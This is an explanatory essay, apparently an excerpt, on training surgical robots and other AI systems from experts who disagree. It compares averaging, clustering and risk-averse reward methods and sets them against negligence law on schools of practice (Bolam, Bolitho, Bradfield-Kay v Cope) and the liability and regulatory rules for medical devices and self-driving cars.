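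Another option is to average only the worst scores, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. The average of the worst half of the ten scores is 0.4, which favours the technique, and the average of the worst fifth is −3.5, which rules it out. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers use this measure to train language models, but they average the scores of the worst answers a model might give, not the scores from the raters least happy with an answer.

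Zou and colleagues report that DARC reduces disagreement and the risk of very low scores while keeping average quality competitive. But developers rarely have scores from several people for every answer, so in practice DARC estimates disagreement from how much a reward model's scores change under small perturbations. The researchers checked this estimate against human disagreement about chatbot answers, and it would need to be checked again for surgery, where a reward model could give steady scores to a technique that surgeons disagree about.

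Penalising spread can also override a unanimous preference. Suppose half of the experts score technique X at 2, half score it at 10, and all score technique Y at 1, so they all prefer X. A bell curve fitted to X's scores has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4. Its low end is −3.3, so a cautious system picks Y. DARC gives X a value of 2.7 at β = 1 and correctly ranks it above Y, but its optional cap on disagreement could still exclude X.

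### Whether the strictest expert gets a veto

One objection to optimising the low end is that it lets one expert overrule everyone else. With ten experts and a 1% cut-off, a model that reproduced their scores exactly would rank each technique by its lowest score. Any expert could then block a technique by scoring it low enough, whether sincerely or not.

Experts may also give each other's techniques low scores. Surgeon C might mark D's down for the hard pulling, and D might mark C's down for coming so close to the duct. The technique with the highest low end in its predicted scores could then be a blend of the two, 2 newtons at 8 millimetres, unless someone has asked the surgeons whether they could operate that way. A blend that nobody has judged could even win by accident, because the predicted spread may be narrow for a technique the model has no data on. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed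 that spread to reflect disagreement, not a lack of data.

Still, a veto is sometimes reasonable. If one surgeon in ten says that a technique will injure patients, and all ten accept a slightly slower alternative, little is lost by using the alternative while someone investigates. A veto is much harder to justify if the alternative also does harm. For example, a chatbot would probably have to state everywhere that it is an AI to satisfy the strictest psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues, but another psychiatrist worried that cold answers would drive people away from help.

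A low score may not reflect an objection. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous answers to a single comparison can't distinguish lasting disagreement from random answers or ties. An even split could come from two camps that always disagree, from people answering at random, or from people who find the options equally good but have to pick one.

Asking the same people again would help, because

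(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement between one person's two answers) = τ / 2

where τ measures lasting disagreement. With two equal and consistent camps, two people disagree half of the time and nobody changes their answer, so τ is 1. With random answers, both rates are one half and τ is 0. Ties give the same result as random answers, so raters also need a way to say that they have no preference. The formula assumes that people don't remember their first answer.

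Even when experts keep disagreeing, a hospital doesn't have to choose one technique. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target, and low-end optimisation does this whenever it picks one technique for everybody. A hospital could instead keep C's and D's techniques as separate options and hold both to the same limit on injuries. A strict expert's objection could suspend one of them until someone has checked it against patients' records, but it wouldn't decide the outcome.

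## Court cases and rules: who answers for a merged technique

The main English test for negligence when competent practitioners disagree comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant or restraints. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body of medical men" accepts as proper, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital. Under this test, Surgeon A and Surgeon B could both have a good defence, and neither would have to show that their technique was better.

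The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, strengthened this protection in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, reported in 1984. Two consultants had decided on an operation that turned out to be unnecessary, and the trial judge preferred the experts who criticised them. Lord Scarman held that neither hindsight nor a preference for one respectable body of opinion over another is enough to find negligence. A judge who follows Maynard does not look for a middle course between two schools, as averaging does. i-law's *Illustration of the application of the Bolam defence* describes a 2013 case about knee surgery in which a responsible body of opinion logically supported each of two methods.

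### When a common practice is still negligent

The House of Lords added a condition in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, had two episodes of severe breathing difficulty in hospital, and the doctor on call did not come. After a third episode his heart stopped, and he suffered brain damage and later died. A breathing tube would have prevented this, but the doctor testified that she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The court therefore had to decide whether leaving the tube out would have been negligent. Five experts said that any competent doctor would have inserted it, and three disagreed.

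Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court need not accept an opinion just because distinguished experts sincerely hold it. The opinion must have a logical basis, and the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. He added that a judge will very seldom be right to reject a competent expert's view. The three experts' view met this test, partly because inserting the tube meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child, and Patrick's mother lost. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) criticises the result. The trial judge had doubted the three experts' logic but felt unable to act on this, although judges routinely choose between competing witnesses in other kinds of case.

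A surgeon failed this test in the High Court case *Bradfield-Kay v Cope* (2020). Mr Cope had replaced a patient's left hip in 2009, and the edge of the artificial socket stuck out beyond the bone and irritated a tendon. Experts on both sides agreed that surgeons should avoid this. But the defence expert, who often repaired other surgeons' hip replacements, had seen protruding sockets "quite frequently", and Mr Cope had attended three training sessions without learning to check for them. The judge accepted that a body of surgeons worked this way, but found no logical basis for it. A surgeon could find the problem by running a finger round the rim and could easily reposition the socket, and there was no anatomical reason to leave it protruding in this patient.

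A reward learned from pooled recordings of hip replacements would probably have scored protruding sockets as acceptable, because they were common. Clustering might have put them in a separate group. Being common or forming a distinct cluster does not show that a technique is legitimate.

The same case shows how hard it is to change one part of a technique. After the patient sued, Mr Cope began making sure his sockets didn't protrude. In one later operation he repositioned a socket for this reason, and the joint was no longer stable.

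The judge's finding about another component, the stem, matters even more for merged techniques. Mr Cope had put a smaller stem in the left thigh bone than in the right. The judge accepted that choosing this stem would not be negligent in itself. But the choice was negligent because Mr Cope had not properly checked which stem he had used on the right, and so believed that the two sides would differ by half a millimetre when the real difference was about seven. A choice that would be defensible if a surgeon made it deliberately can therefore be negligent if it results from a careless mistake. A developer whose robot arrives at a combination by accident may gain little by showing that a surgeon could have chosen it on purpose.

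### How many surgeons make a school

English courts don't require a large body of medical opinion to support a doctor's practice. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), eleven specialist spinal surgeons were enough, as Mulheron notes in *Trumping Bolam* (2010). Perera, an orthopaedic surgeon, compares those eleven with a possible thousand.

Pennsylvania has a stricter test. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a patient had nerve damage after leg surgery and blamed the way the surgeon had used a tourniquet. The two sides' experts contradicted each other. The trial judge told the jury that a surgeon isn't liable for following one of two schools of thought if "reputable and respected" experts support it, and the jury found for the surgeon. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ordered a new trial because a "considerable number" of respected professionals must also advocate the treatment. They need not be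 a majority, but a small minority is not enough. The defendant has to prove that the school exists, and if the jury agrees, the defence is complete.

The court declined to say what number is considerable. *Panacea or Pandora's Box*, a law journal note on the case, describes two rival tests in other states: whether a respectable minority supports the treatment, and whether a reasonable and prudent doctor would use it. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided that a school of thought doesn't also need support from published literature.

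None of these tests depends on how many recordings show a technique. If nine surgeons in a dataset use heat and one uses scissors, the one who uses scissors may still belong to a school with thousands of members elsewhere. An unusual technique can also dominate a dataset when a hospital that uses it supplies most of the data.

American law has since moved away from custom. Peters (2024) writes that twentieth-century legal scholars uniformly believed that customary practice set the standard in malpractice cases. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence judges, adopted a different standard. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, care is now judged by what a reasonable physician would do, and customary practice informs that judgment without determining it. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) describes the change as a shift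 to a more patient-centred idea of reasonable care. The new standard has no legal force in a state until its courts or legislature adopt it. Where they do, it will be harder for a defendant to rely on a school of thought alone, but may be easier to defend a new technique that has good results.

### What the patient has to be told

Choosing a technique and telling the patient about it are separate duties. *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (UK Supreme Court, 2023) concerned a cardiologist who had not offered anti-inflammatory drugs to a man who was not in pain at the time and whose diagnosis was unclear. He died the day after leaving hospital. His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs and that a court, not the profession, should decide which alternatives are reasonable.

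The court disagreed and gave an example. Suppose responsible doctors support ten possible treatments, and a doctor decides that only four are reasonable for this patient. If a responsible body of opinion supports that judgement, the doctor need not mention the other six. But the doctor must explain all four, not just the one they prefer. The doctor must also disclose any risk of those four that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant, and the court decides which risks meet that test.

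If a robot can follow either Surgeon A's or Surgeon B's technique, and the supervising surgeon thinks both are reasonable for a patient, McCulloch gives some support for explaining both. But the case was about whether to give a drug, and it's unclear how far the ruling extends to choices within one operation. If the robot was trained on an average of the two techniques, the surgeon can offer only the blend. The surgeon might also struggle to describe its risks, since no one has practised it, and a reasonable patient would probably want to know that.

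### An argument against blended techniques

These cases suggest an argument against averaging. A surgeon who works as A does, or as B does, can call colleagues who work the same way. If an averaged reward leads a robot to use heat two millimetres from the bile duct, the defence has no surgeons who work that way to call. One expert could testify that heat is acceptable and another that working two millimetres away is, but neither would be defending the combination. With clustering or conditioning, the defence can at least identify the school the robot was following. No court appears to have ruled on this argument, or on any injury caused by a machine's blend of several experts' techniques.

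The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Dr Khoo James and Another v Gunapathy d/o Muniandy and another appeal* (2002) suggests how a court might examine evidence for a blend. Two doctors had used a concentrated dose of radiation on what they took to be the remains of a brain tumour, and the patient was left severely disabled. The trial judge found that it was a scar and awarded over 2.5 million Singapore dollars, but the appeal court reversed the decision because logical expert opinion supported the doctors' diagnosis. It interpreted Bolitho as requiring experts to weigh risks and benefits and to reach an internally consistent conclusion that fits known medical facts. An expert can't support an approach while saying they would have done the opposite in the same situation. A's supporters would have that difficulty if they defended heat at two millimetres, since they keep five millimetres away because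 heat spreads. The training procedure can't supply the missing reasoning either, because it matched averages without weighing risks.

One answer is that Bolam protects practices a responsible body accepts, which may include some its members have never used. A developer could show a blend to a panel of surgeons in simulation before it is used on any patient. If they approved it and gave good reasons, the blend might have a body of opinion behind it. They would have to judge the whole combination, because approving heat and distance separately would repeat the original mistake. The same applies to a chatbot trained on averaged psychiatric ratings that match no psychiatrist's own view.

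The blend might also be safer than either original. Suppose A's technique injures the duct in three operations per thousand. If the robot completed 1,000 operations without an injury, that would be reasonably good evidence that its rate was lower than A's, because a robot with A's rate would have only about a 5% chance of doing so. It would be odd for a court to ignore this evidence just because no surgeon uses the blended technique. But the robot's patients would have to be similar to A's, and the results can't justify the decision to operate on the first of them.

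A machine can't be negligent, so a patient would have to sue the surgeon, the hospital or the developer. A surgeon might argue that many responsible colleagues use the same robot, whatever its technique. Mulheron notes that the Bolam test now applies to any profession that requires special skill, so a developer might argue that pooling data is normal engineering practice.

Following common practice has failed as a defence before. In a 1984 case from Hong Kong, solicitors had followed the nearly universal local practice of paying over a mortgage loan in return for the other solicitor's promise to deliver the documents later. The other solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Hong Kong, found the practice unreasonable. The Singapore Court of Appeal warned against treating doctors in the same way, because judges understand legal practice much better than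 medicine. It's hard to predict which approach judges would take to engineers, but "everybody pools the data" would be a weak defence if the developer could have ruled out heat at two millimetres by adding one feature to the reward.

Product liability hardly depends on which school a technique comes from. A claimant has to show that a product was defective, which in the UK and the EU means less safe than people are entitled to expect. *Gee v DePuy* (2018), a judgment published by the National Archives, concerned metal hip implants. The judge compared how often patients needed repeat surgery with different implants, considered whether a few "outlier" surgeons had distorted the figures, and found no defect. A blended technique could pass such a comparison even if one copied faithfully from a named surgeon failed it.

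Naming a school doesn't guarantee a defence in negligence either, as Mr Cope found. The defence also fails if the cluster isn't really a school, or if the robot departs from the technique it was trained on.

### What an investigator could trace

After an injury, an investigator would want to know where the robot's behaviour came from, who chose the technique and whether anyone had tested it. The answers depend on the design.

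| Design | Source of the behaviour | Who chose the technique | What tests can cover | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | All the recordings together | Nobody, unless someone approved the blend | One technique, perhaps one that no expert uses | Each expert's share of the data, the features and weights, any approval |
| Clustering | Mainly one group's recordings | Whoever picked the group for this case | Each group separately | Who is in each group, what the group represents, which group was active |
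| Conditioning | Shared data plus a style setting | Whoever set the style, or the developer if it was a default | Chosen settings, but not everything between them | The setting throughout, who set it, which settings passed testing |

An engineer can partly trace an averaged reward back to individual experts by leaving one out, refitting the reward and seeing what changes. Without the driver who keeps a gap of 1.0 second, for instance, the preferred gap rises from 1.75 seconds to 2.5. This measures the driver's influence, but it doesn't make them responsible for the 1.75-second gap, which they never kept.

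Clustering leaves a manageable number of techniques to test, which is one argument for PREC. Conditioning can allow an unlimited number, so a developer who wants a clear record should let users choose only from settings that have passed testing. If a policy switches techniques at random, the developer should also record the random noise used to make each choice.

In Bolitho, the court had to rely largely on the doctor's own word for what she would have done. With a robot, an investigator could also rerun the software under a different style setting to see what the robot would have done next, if the hospital has kept the exact version of its policy and everything its sensors recorded. This works only up to the first different movement, because the recording doesn't show how the tissue would have responded.

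Bradfield-Kay shows how much such records can matter. The judge found surprisingly little reliable evidence about the angle of the socket. When the patient and Mr Cope gave conflicting accounts of a consultation, the judge relied on a letter Mr Cope had written that day. A robot's log could settle many such questions, though a log of movements doesn't explain why the robot made them. The log can use technique labels instead of names to protect the surgeons in the training data.

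### One standard for cars

British law doesn't recognise schools of driving as it does schools of surgery. A motorist who follows too closely can't escape liability by calling witnesses who do the same. Similarly, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

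The standard for driving concerns the level of safety, so it allows several styles as long as each is safe enough. A blended style doesn't need the support of any school of driving, but learning it from experts doesn't excuse it if it is unsafe. The Highway Code advises a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads. A driver who keeps 2.5 seconds meets that, but a driver who keeps 1.0 second doesn't, and neither does their average of 1.75 seconds.

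Under the Act, the person in the driver's seat is also generally immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives while it is driving itself, and a company must take responsibility for the car's behaviour. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then seek the money from whoever was at fault. No court has yet ruled on how to treat a passenger who chose an assertive driving profile, but the company would be in a weak position to blame the passenger for using a setting it offered.

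### Training data and product liability in the EU

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers AI in many medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems will have to document where their training data came from, how they labelled it and what they assumed it represented. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative. These duties, which don't apply yet, would help an investigator, but the Act's wording on representative data focuses on the people a system will be used on. A dataset could include every kind of patient and still come from one surgeon, or from ten with incompatible techniques.

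The EU's new product liability directive expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer does not. It can also ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove. A developer who has kept no record of whose techniques went into a robot could therefore be more exposed to liability.

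### Surgical AI in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates surgical robots as medical devices. To bring most of them to market, manufacturers have had to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This test compares devices rather than the techniques that different schools of surgery prefer, and a robot that chooses its own movements may not have a close enough equivalent.

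The FDA review route also affects who can sue. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the design of a device that has passed the FDA's fullest review. Makers of devices that took the shorter route have much less protection from these suits.

Since 2022, US law has also let manufacturers get approval in advance for planned changes to a device, including retraining its software. The manufacturer has to describe the changes and how it will test them. For a robot trained on several surgeons, those tests should check the technique as well as the success rate, because retraining can change one without the other.
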